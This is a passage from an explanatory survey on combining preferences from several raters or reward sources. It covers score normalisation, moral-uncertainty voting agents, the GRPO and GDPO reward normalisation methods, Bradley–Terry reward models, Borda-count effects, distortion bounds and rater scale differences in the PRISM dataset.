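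MO-MPO also ignores the overall strength of a source's preferences. If B hardly cared what was on and scored the programmes at 0, 0.001 and 0.0009, B's target would be exactly the same as in the table. If those tiny differences were only errors in the estimated Q-values, the algorithm would still lower the temperature until they moved the policy as far as a real preference would.

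## Putting scores on a common footing by normalising them (1999–2026)

*Normalisation* rescales each source's scores to a common range or spread so that the agent can add them. Shelton's votes and MO-MPO's limits instead leave the scores unchanged and restrict how far each source can move the policy.

### Equal range or equal spread

*Range normalisation* puts each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1:

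u′ = (u − worst) / (best − worst)

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, assumed that people have preferences over lotteries and proved that only one rule meets weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The rule rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Their main change was to the independence condition, which no longer required the collective ranking to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another.

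Normalising changes resident A's scores for programmes X, Y and Z from 100, 0 and 60 to 1, 0 and 0.6, while resident B's scores stay at 0, 1 and 0.9. The sums are 1 for X, 1 for Y and 1.5 for Z, so the household watches Z.

*Variance normalisation* divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. A's standard deviation is about 41.1 and B's about 0.45. The divided scores sum to 2.43 for X, 2.22 for Y and 3.46 for Z, so Z wins again. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend this rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which ethical theory is right, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people.

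Under either rule, B can multiply every score by 1,000 or add 500 to it without changing the result. Stretching some gaps between scores more than others can change the result. If B's score for Z falls from 0.9 to 0.3, B still ranks the programmes in the same order, but Z loses under both rules. The table also includes two alternatives that Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli raised when they argued that range normalisation is arbitrary. All sums count each resident's worst programme as 0.

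| What the rule makes equal | Sums for X, Y, Z if B scores Z at 0.9 | Winner | Sums if B scores Z at 0.3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1, 1, 1.5 | Z | 1, 1, 0.9 | X and Y tie |
| Standard deviation | 2.43, 2.22, 3.46 | Z | 2.43, 2.39, 2.18 | X |
| Average minus worst (Sen) | 1.88, 1.58, 2.55 | Z | 1.88, 2.31, 1.82 | Y |
| Best minus average (Sepielli) | 2.14, 2.73, 3.74 | Z | 2.14, 1.76, 1.82 | X |

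Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on what the scores mean. If they come from choices between lotteries, as Dhillon and Mertens assume, then 0.9 and 0.3 reflect different preferences and the rule should respond to the difference. If B's dial shows only the order in which B ranks the options, the result depends on B's arbitrary choice of where to set it.

### What equal say could mean

All four rules remove differences in scale, but they select different winners when the residents have no obvious compromise. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors compare such rules by asking which gives every source an equal say.

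They first reject Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives, because these treat mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose B scores Z at 0.4, which makes B's preferences the exact reverse of A's. If A and B have equal say, X and Y should then tie, as they do under range and variance normalisation. Sen's alternative instead selects Y, and Sepielli's selects X.

They object that range normalisation uses only the two extreme scores. Suppose the household has ten programmes. B scores the five it likes at 1 and the five it dislikes at 0. A scores its favourite at 1, its least favourite at 0 and the other eight at 0.5. One evening they must choose between A's favourite, which B dislikes, and one of A's 0.5 programmes, which B likes. Under range normalisation, A would gain 0.5 from watching its favourite and B would lose 1, so they watch the programme B likes. Under variance normalisation over all ten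 programmes, A would gain 2.24 and B would lose 2, so they watch A's favourite.

The same effect can be extreme for ethical theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and gives 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Her utilitarianism has a bounded scale, from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalisation makes a single lie as bad on the theory that forbids lying as a drop from the top of that scale to the bottom is on utilitarianism. Sophie must therefore not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her confidence in the ban on lying is only 0.000001%.

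The positive case for variance normalisation begins with geometry. Take a person's scores as the coordinates of a point. A person who scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, so we can measure influence by the distance from a person's point to the nearest point with equal scores. That nearest point gives every option the person's average score m, so the distance is

√[(u₁ − m)² + (u₂ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²],

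which is √n times the standard deviation. Equal distances therefore mean equal standard deviations.

The result depends on using straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports range normalisation. The three philosophers prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that it isn't obviously the right choice.

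Their other argument is based on how much a source benefits from a little extra weight. Suppose the source prefers one option to another by a normalised gap of d, and we raise its weight by a tiny amount p. This changes the decision only if the other option was ahead by less than about p × d, and the chance of that is proportional to d. If the decision changes, the source gains d. So the expected benefit is proportional to d², and the average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance. Extra weight therefore benefits all sources equally only if their variances are equal.

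This proof assumes that we know almost nothing about the other sources' preferences, which is reasonable for a large electorate but less so for two people. If we counted only the chance of changing the decision and ignored the gain, we would equalise the average gap between options instead of the variance. In the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator of the three philosophers is more pessimistic about their joint search for a principled method, and concedes that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

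### Which options count

Any rule of this kind can change its choice when somebody adds an option that nobody wants. Suppose the residents add a fourth programme, W, which A finds as bad as Y and B scores at −2. On the 0–1 scale, B's scores for X, Y and Z become 0.67, 1 and 0.97. The sums are now 1.67 for X, 1 for Y and 1.57 for Z, so the household switches from Z to X. Variance normalisation makes the same switch. B's low score for W widens the spread of B's scores, so normalising them shrinks the gap between X and Z, and B's objection to X counts for less.

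Dhillon and Mertens answer this objection at the start of their article by quoting an argument that independence must be dropped. Sen's impossibility result implied that showing how strongly someone prefers one option to another requires a third option, so the designer can only choose which options to use.

The reference points could be fixed in advance. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the general form of range normalisation, which gives 1 to a "good" option and 0 to a "bad" one, usually but not necessarily the best and the worst. If the household kept Y and X as B's reference points, discovering W would change nothing, though someone would still have to justify choosing those points.

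Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose normalising scores over all the options a person might ever face, weighted by how likely each is to come up, instead of over only the options currently available. They show that normalising separately for each set of available options leads to cycles, because with only two options every normalised gap is the same size and the rule becomes a majority vote. They admit that their version is much harder to apply, because we seldom know where an option lies among everything a person might face, and they present it as a standard for what is right rather than a procedure to follow.

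### People who hardly care, and people who exaggerate

Like MO-MPO, normalisation ignores how much each resident cares overall, so a resident who barely minds what is on gets as much say as one who minds a lot. Normalising over many evenings partly meets this objection. If B cares about football finals and little else, B's gaps will be small on ordinary evenings and large on the night of a final. But someone who cares little about television in general would still get a full share. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that this may be fair. A "utility monster" with extremely strong preferences would otherwise control every decision, and we might want to damp those preferences even if we could measure them. They note that this defence works better for people than for theories, since giving a theory little influence does not wrong it.

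Raters can also still exaggerate within a normalised scale. Suppose B's honest score for Z is 0.45. Range normalisation gives X, Y and Z sums of 1, 1 and 1.05, so Z wins, which is worth 0.45 to B. If B reports 0 for Z instead, X and Y tie, and a coin toss between them is worth 0.5 to B. If B's honest score for Z were 0.9, the same lie would leave B 0.4 worse off.

B can also gain by hiding a strong feeling. In the example with W, an honest B ends up with X, B's worst option of the original three. If B pretends that W is no worse than X, the gap between X and Z again takes up more of B's scale, and Z wins under both rules. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports a general result: no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is immune to lying unless one source is a dictator. The usual reply is that some sources can't lie, because the agent can calculate the preferences of a theory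 or a software module directly, but this doesn't apply to human raters.

### Agents that are unsure about ethics

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained agents on two ethical theories whose reward scales could not be compared. Each theory had its own reward function and a *credence*, the designer's degree of belief in it. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the scale of its rewards.

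Their tests used grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for between 1 and 10 people, and the agent can reach a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes. An agent that added up the rewards, weighted by its credence in each theory, chose differently when the deontological penalty for using the switch went from −1 to −10, even though that theory's preferences stayed the same. With variance normalisation, the agent made the same choices under both penalties.

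Ecoffet and Lehman compared two ways of combining the theories. In *Nash voting*, each theory has an equal budget for the whole episode. At every step it votes for or against each action, with larger votes using up more of its budget, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting the votes by credence. Two neural networks learn to vote, each trained to maximise its own theory's return. Like Shelton's algorithm, this looks for a Nash equilibrium among sources with limited budgets, but the agent always takes the winning action instead of drawing one at random. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided random choice because a theory with a credence of 0.1% might favour a catastrophic action, and an agent that chose at random at every step would eventually take it.

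*Variance voting* removes the tactics by making each theory's votes proportional to its Q-values:

vote for action a = Σᵢ Cᵢ [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the theory's credence, μᵢ(s) is its average Q-value in situation s, and σᵢ² is the variance of its Q-values within a situation, averaged over the situations the agent meets. Because of this averaging, a theory's vote is stronger when more is at stake for it. The agent learns the Q-values with a version of Sarsa, for the reason Russell and Zimdars gave. Ecoffet and Lehman tried Q-learning on a task where the agent must lie to a guard before it can push a man onto the tracks. The agent often lied and then did not push him, which was not the best outcome under either theory.

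In the basic trolley problem, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the track, because each theory had only one decision to influence and used its whole voting budget on it. When an episode contained two trolley problems, the theories kept some of their budget for the second if the first had low stakes.

Variance voting responded to the number of people, X, even with a single decision. This is because, when the problem is reduced to one choice between two actions, the deontological gap is always 1, while the utilitarian gap is X − 1 and has a larger spread across episodes. After normalisation, an agent with equal credence in both theories should use the switch if X is above about 6.2. With 70% credence in utilitarianism, the threshold falls to about 3.2.

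Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise, just as Shelton's votes fail to find Z. In the second environment, the agent could push a large man onto the tracks, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

| | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian reward | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological reward | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best action under utilitarianism, and under deontology it is far better than pushing. Nash voting almost never chose it, while variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close. Nash voting did sometimes compromise if the networks had trained without information about which theory they were facing, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason it otherwise rarely did.

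Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never took this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously used the switch. In the simplified calculation, the threshold for using the switch at equal credence rises from 6.2 people to about 32, more than ever appear on the track. Nash voting was unaffected. The designer could delete an action that every theory rejects, but the doomsday action would return if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured it.

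These results come from one training run per variant, and Nash voting often failed to settle. In unstable cases, Ecoffet and Lehman show the stage of training they thought best represented the equilibrium. Variance voting was steadier, although they constructed a case in which it can never settle because each choice shifts the variances in favour of the other.

### Normalising each reward in language-model training

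Developers of language models face a version of the same problem when they reward a model for several things at once, such as correct answers and brevity. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

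Developers who use several rewards have usually added them up and then normalised the total, which leaves the individual rewards on their original scales. According to *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, rewards with a high variance can then dominate the total even if the others have substantial weights.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order, normalising each reward separately within the group before adding the results. It then normalises the totals across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. If the three programmes were a group of answers and the residents' scores were two rewards, GDPO would be equivalent to variance normalisation, and Z would have the highest advantage. GRPO would favour X, or Y if B multiplied every score by 1,000.

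Liu and colleagues were more concerned about lost information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each is scored on two rewards that can be 0 or 1. One answer scores 0 on both rewards, and the other scores 1 on either one or both. GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of 0.71 in either case, because it divides by the spread of the total rewards. Their method gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both, before the final step.

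They compared the methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. The table gives some of the results, and those for tool use are averages over five training runs. "Too long" means over 4,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
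| Tool use, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1 7B, three rewards | Tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
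| | Code with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The gain is therefore clearest in answer length, and on AIME both methods left the models less accurate than before training. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and on the tool-use task the smaller model never learned the required format.

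Rescaling can also magnify random errors, as it did in Fan and colleagues' tests. But most of the rewards in the GDPO tests were automatic checks, such as whether an answer was short enough or a program ran, so they contained little random error.

Putting the rewards on a common scale didn't give them equal influence on what the model learned. Models quickly learned to stay within the length limit because this was easier than getting the mathematics right, and accuracy fell at first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With this change, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

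GDPO also normalises within each prompt, so it has the weakness that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues identified in normalising each menu separately. In a group of two answers, a reward that differs by 0.01 between them contributes as much as one that differs by 6. The final step can't undo this because it rescales only the totals.

Other developers soon applied the method to image prompts (*APE*, 2026), molecule design (*C-MORAL*, 2026) and search agents (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026). All these systems use rewards that software can compute for every answer in a group. But human raters usually score only a few answers each, which makes it much harder to estimate a rater's average and spread.

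## Comparisons instead of scores (2017–2026)

The television system could ask resident B which of two programmes B prefers, instead of asking B to score every programme. B's answer is the same whether B's dial runs to 1 or to 1,000, and whether or not the dial stretches some gaps and shrinks others. Comparisons are therefore unaffected by any monotonic change to the scale, which is the invariance Shelton wanted. But each answer shows only which programme B prefers, not by how much, since B prefers Z to X whether B's score for Z is 0.9 or 0.3.

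Most of the human feedback behind chat models consists of comparisons. RLHF as developers now practise it goes back to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then pool the picks and fit a single reward model to them, without accounting for who made each pick.

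### The Bradley–Terry model

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the canonical reward model is based on the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each item a score r and assumes that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2.2 gives 90%, and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%. For chat models, a neural network computes the score from the prompt and the answer. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

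log(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)).

This loss is close to zero if the chosen answer has a much higher score and large if the scores are in the wrong order. It depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss.

Developers then train the chat model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the final probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(cr), where r is the answer's score and c sets how strongly training favours high scores. The sizes of the gaps between scores therefore matter again, as well as their order.

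### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

If all raters had the same underlying scores and differed only by chance, the Bradley–Terry model could recover those scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that when raters' underlying scores differ, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, which here means the share of comparisons an answer wins against a randomly chosen alternative.

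The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in answer y's score makes no difference, and this is true only if y's predicted wins match its actual wins:

average of P(y over z) = average of 1 / (1 + e^−(r_y − r_z)),

where both averages run over the alternatives z. The right-hand side rises with r_y, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly drawn pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score it likes. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929.

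A and B rank X, Y and Z in opposite orders, so the three tie on Borda count and the reward model gives them the same score. It would also score them equally if both residents were indifferent and chose by tossing a coin.

The count can differ from majority rule. Suppose three residents rank the programmes X, Z, Y and two rank them Z, Y, X. X beats each of the others three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. Z narrowly loses to X but beats Y on every vote, so it wins 70% and gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting. X then wins both its contests and comes first.

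Z wins only when Y is among the options, because X beats Z directly. The result also depends on how many versions of each option there are. If we add three near-copies of X that nobody can tell apart from it, X wins 54% of its comparisons and Z only 52%. Chat models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer then has to decide what counts as close.

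### A strong preference that the count misses

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The others may be able to afford college only if they learn about the grant.

Suppose 80% of users value an answer at 0.5 if it mentions the grant and 0.6 if it doesn't, while the other 20% value it at 1 if it mentions the grant and 0 if it doesn't. The average value is 0.6 with the mention and 0.48 without it. But the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so its fitted score is 1.39 lower than the other answer's. If the assistant originally mentioned the grant half the time, training with c = 1 reduces this to 20%, and training with c = 3 reduces it to less than 2%.

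Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile across raters, where a rater's percentile for an answer is the share of answers that rater likes less. Pooling comparisons therefore normalises each rater's scores by replacing them with percentiles. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, this compresses the extremes, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

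The pooled ranking does match average utility if raters' departures from the average behave like random errors, independent and with the same spread for every answer. That may describe raters who misjudge a shared standard of quality, but not the students, who disagree because their needs differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

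*Distributional preference learning* aims to detect disagreement by giving each answer a distribution of scores, described for example by a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. Answers that receive conflicting judgments get a wide distribution. A cautious developer can then rank answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions, which penalises contested answers.

They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had been told to pick the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The data given to the reward models didn't include which instruction applied to each comparison, so the two instructions worked like two groups of raters. The researchers then used prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

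| Reward model | Comparisons used | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| A probability for each of several score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
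| Probabilities for score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions did best among the models trained on both kinds of comparison, although they lost about two points of accuracy. But they penalise every answer that users disagree about, whatever the reason, so they could also penalise information about the Pell Grant.

### Consistency becomes the new scale

Another way to stop the majority from drowning out other raters is to fit a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons and add up the models' scores. Nobody has supplied a number, so the private scales seem to have gone. But the fitted scores still have a unit, and it depends on how consistently each rater chooses. If a rater picks X over Y with probability p, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of

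r_X − r_Y = log [p / (1 − p)].

If a rater picks X over Y 99% of the time, the estimated reward gap is 4.6. If they pick it 90% of the time, the gap is 2.2. When one person compares different pairs, a larger gap can reflect a stronger preference, because people choose more reliably between options they value very differently. But when two raters have different gaps for the same pair, the difference may only show that one of them pays more attention.

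Suppose a rater's fitted gap is the true difference in utility multiplied by β, which measures how reliably that rater chooses. A gap of 4.6 could come from a difference of 1 and a β of 4.6, or from a difference of 0.5 and a β of 9.2. Both produce the same choices, so the data can't separate β from the difference in utility, and fitted gaps are as ambiguous as the residents' dial readings.

A rater who always picks X over Y would get an infinite gap between the two scores. A penalty on large scores keeps the gap finite, but its size then depends on the number of comparisons. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared scores, the gap is about 2.1 after 10 comparisons and 3.9 after 100.

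Suppose two raters each pick X over Y 90% of the time, and a third picks Y 99% of the time. If the developer adds up the raters' log-odds, the first two give X a combined lead of 4.4, but the third gives Y a lead of 4.6, so Y wins. If the developer instead pools equal numbers of comparisons from all three, X wins with 60% of them. Pooling limits the advantage of a more consistent rater because each rater's share of choices for an option is capped at 100%, while log-odds have no upper limit.

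### Limiting the reward for a high score

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a transform that makes very high scores count for less. They pick a reference answer for each prompt and replace the score r with

u = log [1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))].

This *log-sigmoid* transform is the logarithm of the probability that a judge prefers the answer over the reference. Suppose one answer beats a good reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, a difference a person would hardly notice. With c = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. Training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

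Wang and colleagues wanted to combine scores for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good on every property, if "good" means beating the reference and judgments of the different properties are independent. In their example, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw scores add up to 4.4 for both answers. The first answer has an 81% probability of being good on both properties and the second has a 45% probability, so the first has the higher transformed sum.

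They tested the method with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared it with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. Chat models trained with the transformed sum improved more on both properties together, as measured by separate evaluator models. On helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference score and applying the log-sigmoid improved the results only when used together.

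These tests combined properties rather than people. If we apply the transform to the three raters, the winner depends on the reference.

| Method | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pooled comparisons won | 60% | 40% | X |
| Sum of the three raters' scores, each centred on zero | −0.10 | 0.10 | Y |
| Probability that all three find it good, with X as reference | 12.5% | 1.0% | X |
| The same, with Y as reference | 0.8% | 12.5% | Y |
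| The same, with a reference halfway between X and Y for each rater | 5.1% | 5.7% | Y |

The reference serves much the same purpose as the fallback in Nash's bargaining product. Both methods multiply together one number per person, and changing the reference or fallback can change which option they choose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference acts as a weight.

The transform also limits only the high end of the scale. Once an answer is well above the reference, a rater's extra enthusiasm adds little, but below the reference the transform is almost a straight line. An answer that beats the reference 1% of the time scores −4.6, and one that beats it 10% of the time scores −2.3. A steady rater's dislike therefore still outweighs a less steady rater's.

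### What Park and colleagues' axioms need

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) also estimate a reward function for each rater. They combine these functions using a family of rules that satisfies six axioms from social choice theory. Arrow's theorem rules out an ideal method for combining rankings, so they work with numerical rewards instead.

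Sen showed that numbers help only if they are comparable between people. Park and colleagues get this comparability by assuming that, for every rater, the probability of preferring one answer to another is the same increasing function of the difference in that rater's rewards. A one-unit difference in reward therefore corresponds to equally consistent choices for every rater. If raters differ in how carefully they choose, the model treats a careful rater as someone with stronger preferences.

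They also assume that everyone's rewards lie between the same two limits, −R_max and R_max. This caps the rewards without normalising them, because one rater may use the whole range and another only a tenth of it.

Raters' choices don't show where anybody's zero is, so using a rule that favours the worst-off rater also requires assuming a common reference point, such as an answer that counts as zero for everyone.

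Park and colleagues also consider raters who divide 100% among the possible answers according to how much they like each one. They show that their rule for combining these percentages is equivalent to their rules for combining rewards under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. In that model, the reward gap between two answers depends on how strongly a rater states a preference. The gap is 4.6 for a rater who gives one answer 99% and 2.2 for a rater who gives it 90%.

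### Contradicting a unanimous preference

The link to the Borda count assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives other answers. A real reward model computes every score from the same limited set of parameters, because it has to score answers it has never seen. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Luise Ge and others (2024) that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even if every rater prefers the second. This can happen with the Bradley–Terry loss and many similar losses. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer models.

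Suppose, for example, that a reward model's only inputs are the number of jokes in an answer and the percentage of its claims that are accurate. Three-quarters of raters pick whichever answer has more jokes, and the rest pick the one with fewer. If two answers have the same number of jokes, everyone picks the more accurate one. Raters compare all six pairs of the answers below equally often.

| Answer | Jokes | Accurate claims | Fitted score |
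|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 51% | −0.05 |
| R | 1 | 50% | 0.70 |
| S | 5 | 90% | 1.37 |

Everyone prefers Q to P, but the model scores P higher because it adds 0.70 points for each joke and subtracts about 0.05 for each percentage point of accuracy. One extra joke wins 75% of comparisons, and so do five, because the same raters like jokes each time. A model that adds the same amount for every joke would predict that S wins far more often than it does. S is also much more accurate than the others, so the model lowers its score by penalising accuracy.

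The model could have represented any one of these raters correctly, for example with 1 point per joke and 0.01 points per percentage point of accuracy. The error comes from fitting one set of weights to raters who disagree. Raters rarely agree completely, but a method that can overrule them when they do offers little protection to smaller majorities.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

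Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with gaps of β times their differences in utility. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

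(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options, even with unlimited users. If people pick their worst option over their best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

The reason is that as a preference grows stronger, each further increase changes choices less. Suppose 19% of viewers value a documentary at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With β = 4.6, the documentary's fans pick it 99% of the time, 49 points above an even chance. The others pick the alternative 61% of the time, only 11 points above. The fans' preference is ten times as strong but shifts their choices only about four times as much. The two groups cancel out, so every pair of programmes splits evenly and nobody can tell from the data which one is the documentary, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of any other programme is 0.08.

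Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which works without a reward model. It looks for a mix of answers that is preferred at least half the time over every other mix in the pooled comparisons. The table gives their bounds for β = 4.6. The upper limit for RLHF without restrictions follows from their formula.

| Method | Free choice of answers | Model must stay close to its original behaviour |
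|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β |

RLHF does worse in the second case because its scores depend on which answers raters compared. Suppose raters mostly compared answers a and b with a popular third answer, c, and rarely with each other. The fitted scores may put a and b in the wrong order. This does little harm if the chat model can switch to c, but a model that hardly ever produced c has to choose between a and b. If developers also pair up answers in a skewed way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. These are worst cases. Gölz and colleagues give only a lower bound for when the compared answers come from the original model itself, and otherwise leave open how RLHF performs there.

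Their more encouraging results rely on everyone having the same β. The inconsistency of people's choices then shows how strong their preferences are, since someone who hardly cares will often change their choice. If choices were perfectly consistent, the Borda count's distortion would be infinite. If viewers instead differ in how carefully they choose, a careful viewer with mild preferences looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences, and the bound no longer applies as stated.

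Collecting slightly more information from each rater could help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Should strong preferences count for more?

The Pell Grant example illustrates why strength of preference matters. A comparison gives the same weight to a student who needs the information as to one who finds it slightly annoying, so minor convenience for a large group can override a small group's serious need. A method meant to make users as well off as possible on average has to account for this difference.

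On the other side, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A small group that feels very strongly about a political question might decide how a chatbot answers it for everyone. Counting the strength of preferences would also give raters a reason to exaggerate. Elections deliberately give passionate and lukewarm voters one vote each, and many people regard that as fair.

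The Borda count rewards answers that most people find acceptable. Critics object that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Knowing how strongly each rater prefers each answer wouldn't determine which answer is best either. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both answers have the same average utility, but the first has a higher product of utilities.

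In the grant example, much of the conflict comes from giving every student the same answer. An assistant that knew each student's family income could mention the grant to those who might qualify, without measuring how strongly anyone felt about it.

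## Estimating each rater's scale and capping each rater's influence (2021–2026)

Normalisation estimates a rater's scale from that rater's scores alone, which is unreliable if the rater has scored only a few items. Some researchers also use other raters' scores to estimate each rater's scale. Others limit how far one rater can move the result, in case the estimate is wrong or the rater is trying to manipulate the result.

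### How differently people use a scale

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so participants wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The researchers chose scores over comparisons partly to capture how strong people's preferences were, but accepted that scores are harder than rankings to compare between people.

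Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured how much 1,394 of these participants differed. For each person, he fitted a straight line relating their scores to those of a shared reward model. The lines' offsets, roughly each person's usual score, had a standard deviation of 10.8 points. If the offsets follow a bell curve, the usual scores of two randomly chosen people differ by about 12 points on average. The slopes had a standard deviation of 5.1 points per unit of the reward model's score.

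Demographic groups explain very little of this. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English, and found only one statistically reliable link, between gender and the offset. It accounted for 1.8% of the variation, so correcting for each group couldn't replace correcting for each person.

These differences may reflect more than scoring habits. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so a person with a low offset may score harshly, may have asked harder questions, or may dislike chatbots.

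Individual raters are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave the same model's identical answer to the same prompt two scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. Adjusting each person's offset and slope can't remove them, because the adjusted line still predicts the same score both times.

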